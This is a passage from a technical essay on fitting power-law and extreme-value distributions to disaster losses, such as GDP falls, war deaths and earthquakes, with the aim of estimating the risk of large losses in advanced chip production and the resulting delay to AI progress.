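| Two-part law: exponent below the cutoff | 10.10 (7.37–15.17) | 10.51 (8.67–20.98) |
| Two-part law: cutoff | 27.5% fall | 32% fall |
| Two-part law: exponent above the cutoff | 4.16 (2.66–6.14) | 3.53 (2.39–6.07) |
| Disasters above the cutoff | 22 of 99 | 21 of 157 |
| Share of falls above 10% that exceed 50%, single law | 2.5% | 1.8% |
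| Share of falls above 10% that exceed 50%, two-part law | 5.0% | 4.8% |

The 9.5% figure is therefore about twice what the better-fitting model implies. Moderate disasters become rarer with size much faster than an exponent of 4 implies, so relatively few reach the cutoff. The 5% is also uncertain. If 22% of consumption disasters pass the cutoff, as in the data, the confidence interval for the upper exponent implies that between 2% and 8% of all disasters exceed 50%.

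An earlier draft, Barro and Jin (2009), gave an exponent near 5, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 7. That was a density exponent, which is one higher than the tail exponent, so the tail exponent was already near 4, with an interval of 2.5 to 6. The exponent in the later version differs only because Barro and Jin changed their notation.

The Overcoming Bias post *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks* cited the draft to argue that economic downturns lack the long tails of wars and epidemics and so do not threaten civilisation. The data support a thinner tail for the downturns on record, but they can't rule out a much rarer kind of disaster with a heavier tail, as Barro and Jin point out. If such a disaster had a 0.01% chance of striking each country each year, the chance that their 4,653 annual observations of GDP would include none is (1 − 0.0001)^4653, or 63%.

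The record has other weaknesses:

- **Missing disasters.** Data are often missing for the worst periods, because governments have collapsed or are fighting wars. Figures for Russia that arrived too late for the study show falls of 62% in GDP and 71% in consumption between 1913 and 1921. Barro and Jin argue that such gaps bias the fitted exponent only slightly, since few disasters are that large.
- **Dependence.** The world wars and the Great Depression struck many countries at once but count as a separate disaster in each. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the confidence intervals.
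- **Sensitivity to the minimum fall.** Raising the minimum to 14.5% barely changed the upper exponent for consumption, from 4.16 to 4.05, but raised the one for GDP from 3.53 to 4.77.
- **Recovery.** Barro and Jin cite later research which found that, on average, only half the fall in consumption was permanent. A peak-to-trough fall does not show how long the loss lasted.

### The dispute over which variable to fit

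*Is it a power law distribution?* (Pueyo, 2013) fitted the proportional fall b instead of z, using a later version of the data with 691 contractions of all sizes in 39 countries. Pueyo's method starts with a range of falls that a power law fits well and widens it until a lognormal begins to fit noticeably better. The final range ran from about 5% to 50% and contained 263 contractions. Within it, the density exponent was 1.77, with a 90% interval of 1.61 to 1.94, so the tail exponent was 0.77.

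Similar data can give exponents of both 0.77 and 4 because b and z grow at different rates. Going from a 10% fall to a 20% fall doubles b but raises z by only 12.5%, from 1.11 to 1.25. The same drop in frequency therefore gives a much larger exponent in z. With Pueyo's exponent and no upper limit, a power law would predict that 29% of falls larger than 10% also exceed 50%, and that 17% exceed 100%, which no fall can do. Pueyo avoids this by ending the power law at 50%.

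Barro and Jin's heavy-tailed power law in z becomes a generalized Pareto distribution with an upper limit of 100% when rewritten in terms of b. Its shape parameter is negative, ξ = −1/a, which gives −0.25 for a = 4.

When Pueyo compared the two forms, his power law fitted falls between about 5% and 32% better, with a likelihood ratio of about 1,300 to 1. But that range includes many contractions below Barro and Jin's 10% minimum, and with fewer observations he could not tell which form fitted better. For the 30 largest falls, the ratio was only about 2 to 1 in favour of his power law. Above 50% the two fitted almost equally well, and Pueyo considered Barro and Jin's form more likely there because it accounts for the fact that a fall cannot exceed 100%.

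His evidence is strong for moderate contractions but doesn't settle the question for the large ones, which matter most here. For those, z is the safer choice because it builds in the limit without an arbitrary cutoff. Pueyo's list also provides a rough check on the two-part law. It contains eight falls of more than 50%, which closely matches 5% of Barro and Jin's 157 GDP disasters (about eight) but not 9.5% (about fifteen). The match is partly luck, because the two lists differ somewhat in their countries and definitions of a contraction.

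### The exponents compared

The last column of the table gives the share of losses above the threshold that also exceed ten times the threshold, if the power law continues that far.

| Loss | Source | Tail exponent | Exceed ten times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, all disasters | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 0.48 | 33% |
| Deaths, earthquakes | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 0.51 | 31% |
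| Deaths, storms | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 0.65 | 22% |
| Deaths, wars of all kinds | Chatterjee and Chakrabarti | 0.63 | 23% |
| Cost of nuclear accidents | Chen and Wang | 0.6–0.7 | 20–25% |
| Banks' operational losses | Moscadelli | 0.72–1.18 | 7–19% |
| Share price moves | *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations* | about 3 | 0.1% |
| Fall in GDP, b, from about 5% to 50% | Pueyo | 0.77 | none, since the fit ends at 50% |
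| GDP ratio z, above 1.47 | Barro and Jin | 3.53 | 0.03% |
| Consumption ratio z, above 1.38 | Barro and Jin | 4.16 | 0.007% |

### Why the same war looks unbounded in deaths and moderate in GDP

The Second World War is a single event in the war record, about 2,100 times as deadly as the median war. Barro and Jin count it as a separate disaster in each country whose economy shrank enough, and none of these falls could exceed 100%. The largest possible fall in GDP is therefore only ten times a 10% fall, while the world has enough people that a war could in principle be a million times as deadly as one that kills 1,000 soldiers.

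GDP also includes war production. The United States had no GDP disaster during the Second World War. Its GDP later fell by more than 10% to a low in 1947, but Barro and Jin link that fall to demobilisation, and consumption did not decline. Dividing GDP by population also hides some of the damage. If a war kills a tenth of the population and output falls by a tenth, GDP per person does not change.

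To reconcile the exponents, the link between deaths and output would have to be weak. If z grew as deaths to the power c, the rule for converting units would turn a tail exponent of 0.53 for deaths into 4 for z when c = 0.53/4, or about 0.13. Ten times as many deaths would then raise z by 36%, which turns a 10% fall in output into a 34% fall. This is only an illustration, since many economic disasters had nothing to do with war.

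### Which series most resembles lost chip output

Of these losses, the falls in GDP studied by Barro and Jin are the most similar in form to lost chip output. Both are shares of normal production, cannot exceed 100%, and can last for years. Barro and Jin's ratio z is the same kind of quantity as R, the ratio of planned to actual compute, whose logarithm determines the delay to AI progress.

But the exponent of 4 probably understates the chance of large chip losses. A national economy contains thousands of industries, and few shocks stop most of them at once. A small number of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips, so one event could stop most production of those chips. With an exponent of 4, only 3% of losses above 10% would exceed 62%, Bloomberg's estimate of Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity. About 1 in 16,000 would exceed 92%, ITIF's figure for the most complex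 logic chips. Yet a single war or blockade could cause a loss of either size, even though world GDP falls by only 9.6% in Bloomberg's war scenario.

Insurance and operational losses are a better guide to this concentration, because one fire, fraud or failed system can account for most of a year's total. Their tail exponents are mostly around 1, although the losses are measured in money, not lost production. Share prices are more relevant to the funding of new data centres than to the output of existing factories.

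An analyst could therefore measure lost chip output with z but try exponents well below 4. With an exponent of 2, about 18% of losses above 10% would exceed 62%, and 0.8% would exceed 92%. With an exponent of 1, the corresponding shares would be 42% and 9%. Lowering the exponent from 4 to 1 makes a 92% loss about 1,400 times as likely. None of these records includes enough losses of chip production to determine which exponent is right.

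## Extreme value methods for a short record

No list of past shocks to chip supply is long enough to determine a tail exponent, and longer records from other hazards give different values for it. Extreme value theory gives analysts a mathematical reason to fit one family of curves to the largest observations, whatever distribution the rest follow.

### The two limit theorems

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem concerns the largest value in each period, such as the worst loss of each decade. Suppose each period contains N independent losses from the same distribution, and an analyst shifts and rescales the largest by constants that depend on N. If the distribution of the result settles into a fixed form as N grows, that form must be a generalized extreme value distribution:

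H(x) = exp[−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)].

A Pareto distribution with a threshold of 1 shows how this happens. Each loss is below x with probability 1 − x^(−a), so all N are below x with probability (1 − x^(−a))^N. Substituting x = N^(1/a) y, which measures the largest loss in units of N^(1/a), gives (1 − y^(−a)/N)^N. As N grows, this approaches exp(−y^(−a)), which is the formula above with ξ = 1/a and y in place of 1 + ξx.

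The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns exceedances of a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, as the threshold rises towards the largest possible loss, the amounts by which losses exceed it approach the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The shape parameter ξ is the same in both theorems. A positive ξ again means a power-law tail, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means an upper limit at u + σ/|ξ|. The pure power law is the special case in which σ = ξu. The generalized Pareto distribution lets σ vary freely, so it can also fit a tail that is still curved on a log-log plot just above the threshold.

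In their basic form, both theorems require independent losses from one unchanging distribution. Statisticians have extended them to many series with some dependence over time, but a changing distribution is harder to handle, and the chip industry has changed greatly within a few decades. The theorems also require that a limit exists, which is true for most familiar distributions but not for those whose tails fall more slowly than any power law.

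Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems describe a limit that no real threshold reaches. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) points out that extreme value models are only approximations, however large the sample. The approximation can improve very slowly as the threshold rises. A lognormal distribution has ξ = 0 in the limit, but a formula in Belzile and Davison's review implies that a lognormal with s = 2 behaves as if ξ were about 0.87 near the level that one loss in ten exceeds, 0.62 near the one-in-a-hundred level and 0.51 near the one-in-a-thousand level. An analyst who fitted the top tenth of such losses would find a heavy power-law tail and overestimate the chance of much larger losses.

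### Preparing the record

An analyst could apply the first theorem by dividing a century into decades and fitting a distribution to the largest loss from each. This wastes data, because a decade with two severe shocks contributes only one of them. The usual alternative, called peaks over threshold, uses every separate loss above a threshold.

These methods assume that the losses are separate events, but one war can cause several shortages and one storm can cause a week of floods. A common rule groups losses into one cluster if they occur less than a fixed time apart, and keeps only the largest loss in each cluster, called the peak. If damage accumulates, the cluster's total may be a better measure, as long as the analyst uses totals throughout. If 30 recorded losses form 20 clusters, treating all 30 as independent would make the standard error of ξ almost a fifth too small.

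Statistical methods can help to choose the gap, but they need a lot of data. For one method that Belzile and Davison review, the advice is to have at least 80 exceedances at every threshold. With a short record, choosing the gap is largely a matter of judgement, so it helps to report results for more than one gap. Pisarenko and Sornette kept aftershocks in their list of earthquakes because few exceeded the threshold and any rule for removing them would have been more or less arbitrary.

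### Choosing the threshold

A mean-excess plot shows, for each possible threshold v, the average amount by which the losses above v exceed it. If a generalized Pareto distribution holds above u and ξ is below 1, this average is

e(v) = [σ + ξ(v − u)] / (1 − ξ),

a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line rises for a heavy tail, is flat for an exponential one and falls for a tail with an upper limit. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight. If ξ is 1 or more, the true average is infinite and the plot reflects only the accidents of the sample.

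A parameter-stability plot shows the estimate of ξ at each threshold. Raising the threshold from u to v should leave ξ unchanged and increase the scale from σ to σ + ξ(v − u). The analyst picks the lowest threshold whose estimate of ξ is consistent with those at all higher thresholds.

Both plots are hard to read. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds use mostly the same losses, so a stable stretch is weaker evidence than it looks. At high thresholds the intervals are so wide that almost any value is consistent with them. For the rainfall in Padua, Belzile and Davison found that the mean-excess plot seemed to settle only towards 50 millimetres, yet an automated version of the method chose 13.6 millimetres, the lowest candidate threshold. Estimates of the shape ξ varied considerably with the threshold, but the generalized Pareto estimates of the 100-year rainfall hardly changed. An unstable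 ξ is therefore less worrying if the estimate of the quantity of interest is stable.

The River Nidd in England is a well-known difficult case. Its record from 1934 to 1969 contains 154 flood peaks above 65 cubic metres per second. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2023) reports that low thresholds give a very heavy tail, with ξ near 0.5, while high thresholds give a tail with an upper limit, with ξ near −0.5.

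These results show the tradeoff between bias from a low threshold and variance from a high one. Murphy and colleagues try to balance the two automatically. For each candidate threshold, they draw many resamples of the exceedances, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to each one, and measure the average gap between the fitted quantiles and those of the resample. They then choose the threshold with the smallest average gap. High thresholds do badly on this measure because their fits vary so much. For the Nidd, the method gave a threshold of 67.1, close to the bottom of the record, and an estimate for ξ of 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.46. A rival method gave a threshold of 149.1, which leaves about 15 peaks, and an interval from −1.00 to 0.70.

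### A worked example

Suppose a 100-year record contains 20 separate losses above $1 billion. This is about the smallest usable sample, since Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of roughly 20 exceedances. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood and finds σ = 1 and ξ = 0.7.

The T-year return level, x_T, is the loss that shocks exceed once every T years on average. If exceedances of the threshold occur at a rate λ, then x_T satisfies

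λ [1 + ξ(x_T − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ) = 1/T,

which gives

x_T = u + (σ/ξ) [(λT)^ξ − 1].

Here λ = 0.2 per year, so λT = 40 for T = 200 years. The 200-year loss is 1 + (40^0.7 − 1)/0.7, or about $18 billion. Despite the name, such losses don't come at regular intervals. If shocks are independent, the chance of at least one that large is about 5% in any decade and 63% in 200 years.

In large samples, the standard error of ξ is approximately

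(1 + ξ)/√n = 1.7/√20 = 0.38.

The table below shows how the return levels change when ξ moves by about one standard error in either direction, to 0.3 or 1.1. Here σ stays at 1, and losses are in billions of dollars.

| Return period | ξ = 0.3 | ξ = 0.7 | ξ = 1.1 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 100 years | 5.8 | 11 | 25 | 4.2 |
| 200 years | 7.7 | 18 | 53 | 6.8 |
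| 1,000 years | 14 | 58 | 309 | 22 |

The three curves nearly agree on the 20-year loss, which several losses in the record exceed, but they separate quickly at periods longer than the record. The range for the 200-year loss, about $8 billion to $53 billion, is somewhat too wide because a sample that gives a low ξ usually gives a high σ, and these errors tend to offset each other. Allowing for this narrows the range to roughly $9 billion to $41 billion, but that still covers only one standard error each way.

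A 95% interval for ξ runs from about −0.05 to 1.45, so twenty losses are too few to rule out an exponential tail, a tail with an upper limit, or an infinite mean. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 290 exceedances, or more than 1,400 years of data at the same rate.

Uncertainty about the frequency of shocks matters much less. A count of 20 shocks has a standard error of about 4.5, and lowering or raising the count by that much changes the 200-year loss from $18 billion to $15 billion or $21 billion.

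In this example, a higher threshold would make the estimate of ξ less precise. If the fitted curve is right, only about six of the 20 losses exceed $3 billion, and fitting those six alone would raise the standard error of ξ to about 0.7. Fitting a pure power law to all 20 losses would reduce the standard error to ξ/√n, or 0.16, but the extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the power law already holds at $1 billion.

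### Reporting the interval

The simplest interval for a return level is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. In the example, the standard error of the 200-year loss is about $14 billion, so the interval would run from about −$10 billion to $47 billion. The lower limit is impossible, and the upper one is probably too low, because the uncertainty is greater on the high side. A better method is to simulate many records from the fitted distribution, refit the distribution to each one, and take the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting return levels.

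This procedure, called a parametric bootstrap, still treats the threshold as known. Murphy and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption on artificial records of 1,000 values, of which 279 lay above the true threshold. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 79–83% of the time.

They correct this with a double bootstrap. They resample the whole record 200 times, choosing a new threshold and fitting the tail each time, and then simulate and refit 200 records from each fitted tail. The 40,000 return levels reflect uncertainty about the threshold as well as the parameters. On the same artificial data, these intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time and were about 50–60% wider. For the Nidd, the interval for the 100-year flood was 38% wider.

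The double bootstrap can't correct for a poor approximation. With 2,000 values from a normal distribution, whose tail approaches its limit very slowly, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 76–87% of the time. The single bootstrap did worse, at 51–75%. Intervals based on the largest value in each period can also be too narrow. *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (2024) enlarged them for small samples, and the right amount depended on the return period.

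An interval for the 200-year loss covers uncertainty about the distribution, while a predictive interval for the next large loss also allows for chance in future losses. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) calculated both for climate disaster losses measured in European currency, using data through 2023 to predict losses for 2024–2026. The largest past loss lay inside the predictive interval but outside the narrower interval for the 200-year loss. Someone deciding how large a reserve of chips to hold would need the predictive interval.

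### Seventeen earthquakes and false precision

Pisarenko and Sornette showed how uncertain a tail estimate is when it rests on a few events. They pooled records of earthquakes in subduction zones, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. The 17 largest earthquakes, above about magnitude 7.8, departed from the curve that fitted the rest. They fitted a pure power law to the seismic moment (a measure related to the energy released) of these 17 and estimated ξ at 0.64, with 90% limits of 0.38 and 0.89.

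They used the two limits to calculate the chance that an earthquake in the record would exceed about magnitude 8.3. The chance was about 1 in 23,000 with the lower limit and about 1 in 1,700 with the upper one, a 14-fold difference. This range understates the uncertainty because it assumes a pure power law. With the standard error for a generalized Pareto distribution, the 90% limits around the same estimate would be about 0 and 1.3.

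Adding smaller earthquakes makes the estimate more precise, but it then mostly reflects small and medium earthquakes rather than the largest ones. The whole sample of 4,985 gave ξ = 1.51 with a standard error of 0.036, compared with 0.156 for the largest 17. The fit to the whole sample implies that about 31% of earthquakes above magnitude 7.8 also exceed 8.3, whereas the fit to the largest 17 implies about 6%.

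A record of chip shortages could mislead in the same way. Hundreds of brief factory delays would produce a narrow interval for ξ, but they might provide little information about a war that destroyed the factories.

### Pooling regions and hazards

Pooling enlarges the sample by assuming that several regions or hazards have the same ξ. Four records like the one in the example would provide 80 exceedances and halve the standard error to 0.19. The analyst can estimate a separate rate and scale for each hazard, so the hazards need not be equally frequent or severe.

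Pisarenko and Sornette tested whether their 11 subduction zones shared a common distribution before pooling them. The test gave p = 0.07, so they could not reject a common distribution at the 5% level, though they could have at 10%. They also had a geological reason to pool the zones, which have similar tectonics. They kept mid-ocean ridge earthquakes separate because the estimated ξ for those earthquakes was 1.02, more than seven standard errors from the estimate for the subduction zones.

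Such a test is almost useless for short records. With 20 losses in each record, two estimates of ξ would have to differ by more than about 1.05 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss the difference between ξ = 0.3 and ξ = 1.1. The case for pooling then has to rest on knowledge of how the losses arise. An earthquake that damages a chip factory and a war that closes a port may both stop production, but that alone is no reason to expect their losses to have the same ξ.

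Banks face a similar question when they add other banks' losses to their own records. Horbenko and colleagues warn that it is far from clear whether a loss at one bank could happen at another, or on what scale. Databases also differ in the smallest loss they record, which makes comparison harder. Pooled losses must also be independent, unlike the many national disasters that a single world war caused.

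Groups can also be partly pooled. *Structural grouping of extreme value models via graph fused lasso* (2026) penalises differences between related groups, so that similar groups share parameters and dissimilar ones stay separate. In simulations this reduced bias and improved the intervals for several groups, but the intervals still contained the true return level less often than they should have. The analyst must also specify in advance which groups are related.

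### Priors and expert judgement

A Bayesian analyst can add outside knowledge through a prior distribution for ξ. Suppose one expert, thinking of wars and nuclear accidents, expects ξ to be about 1, while another, thinking of less extreme hazards, expects 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the prior and the estimation error both follow bell curves, the combined estimate is the average of the prior mean and the record's estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The record's estimate is 0.7 with a standard error of 0.38, so the first expert arrives at 0.88 and the second at 0.52. With σ kept at 1, the 200-year losses are about $29 billion and $12 billion.

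In both cases the prior has about 62% of the weight and the record has 38%. The combined standard error is 0.24, well below the record's 0.38, but most of that precision comes from the experts, so an analyst should report results under several priors. Experts may find it easier to judge a loss than a shape parameter, and their estimate can be converted to ξ. For example, if σ is 1, a 200-year loss of $30 billion implies a ξ of about 0.89. If an expert based the estimate on the same 20 losses, using it as a prior counts those losses twice.

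Some priors are designed to add as little information as possible. *Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (Sharpe and Juárez, 2019) compared several methods on 33 ten-day falls of more than 5% in the FTSE 100, an index of British shares.

| Method | Estimate of ξ | 95% interval | Fall exceeded in 1% of ten-day periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.38 | −0.07 to 0.83 | 10.0% |
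| Jeffreys prior | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.47 | 9.3% |
| Reference-intrinsic method | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.61 | 10.4% |

The reference-intrinsic method assumes a pure power law. Under that assumption, the standard error is 0.43/√33, or about 0.07, which is enough to explain the method's narrow interval without any contribution from the prior. The assumption also forces ξ to be positive, so the method could not have found an exponential tail. The methods give similar values in the last column because a fall that happens in 1% of periods lies within the range of the data, so their agreement there is not evidence that they would agree about a far rarer crash.

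### Small-sample estimators and extended models

Maximum likelihood estimates can be badly biased in small samples, and the calculation may fail altogether. In McRobie (2018), in *Elemental estimators for the Generalized Extreme Value tail*, standard software produced erratic estimates from samples of seven. McRobie's alternative combines the logarithms of gaps between ordered observations. For a generalized Pareto distribution, the estimate from three losses x₁ > x₂ > x₃ is

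ξ̂ = 2 ln[(x₁ − x₂)/(x₁ − x₃)] − ln[(x₂ − x₃)/(x₁ − x₃)].

This formula is unbiased for every value of ξ, but an individual estimate can still be far from the truth. Losses of 10, 3 and 1 give ξ̂ = 1.0, the value at which the mean becomes infinite. If the largest loss is 5 instead of 10, the estimate becomes −0.7, which implies that losses have an upper limit. In a larger sample, averaging the estimates from many such combinations reduces the scatter. The formula is unbiased only if the losses come exactly from a generalized Pareto distribution, which real losses do only approximately.

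Hydrologists often use L-moments, which are weighted averages of the ordered observations. Belzile and Davison credit them with good small-sample properties, but the method assumes a finite mean. Its estimate of ξ is 2 minus a ratio that is never below 1, so the estimate can't exceed 1. Sharpe and Juárez also found that a version of the method performed poorly when the tail was far from exponential. L-moments are therefore a risky choice for wars or other losses that may have an infinite mean.

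Extended models allow a lower threshold, and so a larger sample, by adding a parameter for the less extreme losses. Papastathopoulos and Tawn (2018), in *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation*, developed three such models, partly to study signs of liver damage in a trial of 606 patients divided among four doses. One raises G(x), the generalized Pareto probability of a value below x, to a power κ. When κ = 1, the model is the ordinary generalized Pareto distribution. Far into the tail, the chance of exceeding x is approximately κ[1 − G(x)], so κ changes the level of the tail but not its shape parameter ξ.

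The model assumes that a single smooth curve links moderate losses to extreme ones. It would not help if the two had different causes, such as routine factory accidents for moderate losses and a war over Taiwan for extreme ones. The gain in precision may also be small, because the model has an extra parameter to estimate that is hard to separate from ξ. For the Padua rainfall, Belzile and Davison found that extended models gave essentially the same 100-year levels as the ordinary one, but tended to give higher upper confidence limits.

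### Checking the result

Refitting without the largest event shows how much the estimates depend on it. If the largest of the 20 losses in the example were $15 billion, removing it would lower ξ from 0.7 to roughly 0.55 and the 200-year loss from $18 billion to about $12 billion. The lower figure is not a better estimate. Horbenko and colleagues favour robust estimators, which limit the influence of any single observation, but they acknowledge that nobody can be certain whether an enormous loss is a freak event or a sign of what may happen again. With so few losses, the largest may be the most informative one in the record.

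Besides comparing several models, Pisarenko and Sornette recommend calculating the chance of an extreme loss at both ends of the confidence interval. They also suggest generating artificial samples from the fitted model. If few of those samples have a largest loss close to the largest observed loss, the model probably has the wrong tail.

Another check is to fit the model to one part of the record and forecast the rest. *Modeling Extreme Events* (2024) used a version of this to adjust a 200-year level estimated from 70 years of daily data. It divided the 21,000 observations into groups, estimated return levels from each group, and compared them with the levels found in the remaining data.

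Such a check has much less power when the record has only 20 losses. Suppose the true ξ is 0.7, but an analyst estimates 0.3 from earlier data and has the right values for σ and the rate. The analyst would then put the 100-year loss at $5.8 billion, although losses at least that large occur about once every 41 years. The chance of seeing none in a 30-year test period is still 48%. Testing ten similar, independent hazards would be more informative, because the analyst would expect three such losses in total over those 30 years, while the true average would be about seven.

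## Losses that cannot exceed a known limit

Power laws fitted to the tails of war deaths, earthquake deaths and some banks' operational losses imply an infinite mean. The true mean must be finite, because deaths cannot exceed the world's population and a bank cannot lose more than its value. The fitted power law must therefore stop holding somewhere between the largest recorded loss and the limit, and the expected loss depends on where and how this happens.

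### Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) developed a method for this problem and applied it to 565 armed conflicts between the years 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The list begins with Boudicca's revolt against the Romans and includes mass killings under Stalin and Mao. They rescaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion, so a conflict in any century that killed 1% of the people then alive counts as 72 million deaths.

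Let y be the rescaled death toll, L the smallest toll in the analysis and H the limit of 7.2 billion. The first step replaces y with

z = L − H ln[(H − y)/(H − L)].

This transformation barely changes the tolls of ordinary wars, but it stretches a toll without limit as it approaches the whole population. A toll of 72 million becomes 72.4 million, half of humanity becomes 5 billion, and 99% of humanity becomes 33 billion. Since z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb could fit a generalized Pareto distribution to it. Above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the shape parameter ξ was 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.63. Fitting the untransformed tolls gave almost the same value, because even the deadliest conflict, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms, killed only 19% of humanity.

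The mean of z is infinite, but every value of z corresponds to a y below H. Converting the fitted distribution back to y gives a finite mean:

E[Y] = L + (H − L) e^q q^a Γ(1 − a, q),

where a = 1/ξ, q = aσ/H and Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function, a standard integral. Cirillo and Taleb call this the shadow mean, because it is not visible in the data. Their result was 36.9 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, 2.08 times the observed average of 17.7 million. The ratio fell from 2.88 with a threshold of 50,000 to 1.85 with a threshold of one million. Another version of the analysis, in Taleb's book, has a heavier tail and ratios of 3.3 to 3.8. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* later applied the same method to pandemic deaths (2020).

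Most of the shadow mean comes from conflicts that have never happened. With the published estimates of ξ and σ, only about one in 200 conflicts above the threshold would kill more than 19% of humanity, but those conflicts would contribute about 60% of the mean.

### Do unreliable death tolls matter?

Ancient death tolls are often little more than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million, or from 240 million to 1.1 billion when rescaled to the modern world population. Some estimates are based on tax censuses, whose counts may have fallen partly because there were fewer tax collectors to count people.

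Cirillo and Taleb checked their estimate of ξ in three ways. They removed up to 10% of the large conflicts at random, 100,000 times, and ξ stayed well above 1 in more than 99% of cases. They also drew 100,000 samples with replacement, and ξ fell to 1 or below in less than 0.5% of them. Then they drew each death toll at random from the range of historians' estimates, which hardly changed ξ.

These checks handle independent errors well, but not errors that many tolls share. If chroniclers generally exaggerated ancient massacres, redrawing tolls between their figures would not remove the bias. More reassuringly, conflicts since 1500 alone give a ξ of 1.47, still well above 1.

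The shadow mean is much less certain than the finding that ξ exceeds 1. Entering the published estimates in the formula gives about 30 million, below the published 36.9 million. If ξ were two standard errors lower or higher, with σ unchanged, the result would be about 15 million or 55 million. That range is 0.8 to 3.1 times the observed average, so the data don't firmly establish that the shadow mean is larger than the observed one. Taleb describes the ratio of the two means in his version as only a general guideline.

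### How the limit drives the mean

A simpler example shows the effect of the limit. Take a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5 and a minimum loss of 1, and cut it off at H. Rescaling the density so that the remaining probabilities add up to one gives a mean of

∫₁^H x × 0.5x^(−1.5) dx / (1 − H^(−0.5)) = (√H − 1)/(1 − 1/√H) = √H.

Raising the limit from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the mean from 100 to 1,000, while the median rises only from 3.92 to 3.99. With the higher limit, half of the mean comes from losses above about 250,000, which are one in 1,000 losses. A record of 100 losses has about a 90% chance of containing none this large, so it would provide almost no evidence about which limit was right.

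For any tail exponent a below 1, the mean grows roughly as H^(1−a), where H is the limit. With Cirillo and Taleb's exponent of 0.63, raising the limit a hundredfold would multiply the mean by about 5.5. Small changes have much less effect, and the shadow mean rose by 9% when they raised H from 7.2 billion to 9 billion. If a is well above 1, even large changes in the limit make little difference. With a = 1.5, raising the limit from 100 to 10,000 raises the mean only from 2.70 to 2.97.

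### Hard cut-offs and tapered tails

A hard cut-off, or truncated power law, assumes that losses follow the power law right up to H and then become impossible. A tapered power law bends down gradually instead. In the version that Corral and Serra (2019), in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution*, apply to earthquakes, the survival function is

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−a) e^(−(x−u)/c).

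The exponential term starts to dominate at roughly the corner value c. Losses above c remain possible but quickly become very rare. A third option is to keep the power law below H and count every loss above H as exactly H.

The table compares the means for a tail exponent of 0.5 and a minimum loss of 1, with c equal to the limit in the tapered case.

| How the tail ends | Mean, limit 10,000 | Mean, limit 1,000,000 |
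|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | 100 | 1,000 |
| Taper | 176 | 1,771 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 176 | 1,771 |
| Larger losses counted as the limit | 199 | 1,999 |

The choice of ending can nearly double the mean, but raising the limit a hundredfold multiplies it by ten. The hard cut-off, or truncation, gives the lowest mean because it spreads the probability of losses above the limit over all the losses below it, most of which are small. In Taleb's figures for conflicts with more than 10,000 deaths, truncation gives a mean of 19 million and Taleb and Cirillo's transformation gives 31 million. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, state that truncation gives the higher mean, which appears to be a mistake.

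*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) cites a review which found that pure and tapered power laws are often hard to tell apart, even in large datasets, because they differ only where there are few observations.

### Where a limit can come from

The largest loss on record is the maximum likelihood estimate of the limit in a truncated power law, but it is usually below the true limit and can never be above it.

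Japan's official hazard map put the largest expected earthquake off Tohoku at about magnitude 7.7. The March 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.1, with a seismic moment more than 100 times that of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. It killed nearly 20,000 people and caused over $300 billion of damage. Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, found that the region's earlier record gave a lower bound of about 8.2 for the corner magnitude but no upper bound.

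They preferred evidence from outside the earthquake record. The movement of tectonic plates determines roughly how much seismic moment earthquakes must release over time. The average release depends on the limit, so they could infer the limit from the total, and got magnitudes of 9.0 to 9.7 for the world's subduction zones. The result is sensitive to the assumed total: doubling it raises the limit eightfold in seismic moment, or by 0.6 of a magnitude. But estimates from such quantitative methods published before 2011 ranged from 8.5 to 9.6, all well above the official figure.

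Corral and Serra found that the global earthquake record was compatible with corner magnitudes from 8.6 to 10.2, a 250-fold range in seismic moment. They expect more data to make this range much narrower by the end of this century. An earlier study had concluded that a reliable estimate could take 200,000 years of data, but Corral and Serra showed that its calculation wrongly kept the largest observed earthquake fixed as the record grew. No record of chip shocks will grow nearly as fast as the global earthquake catalogues, which add more than 200 earthquakes above magnitude 5.75 a year.

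### Dragon kings

Sornette (2009) argued in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* that some of the largest events instead exceed what a power law fitted to the smaller ones predicts. He calls them dragon kings and attributes them to mechanisms, such as positive feedback, that amplify only certain events. For example, when a material breaks under a steady load, the energies of the small cracks follow a power law, but the final rupture releases many times more energy than any of them.

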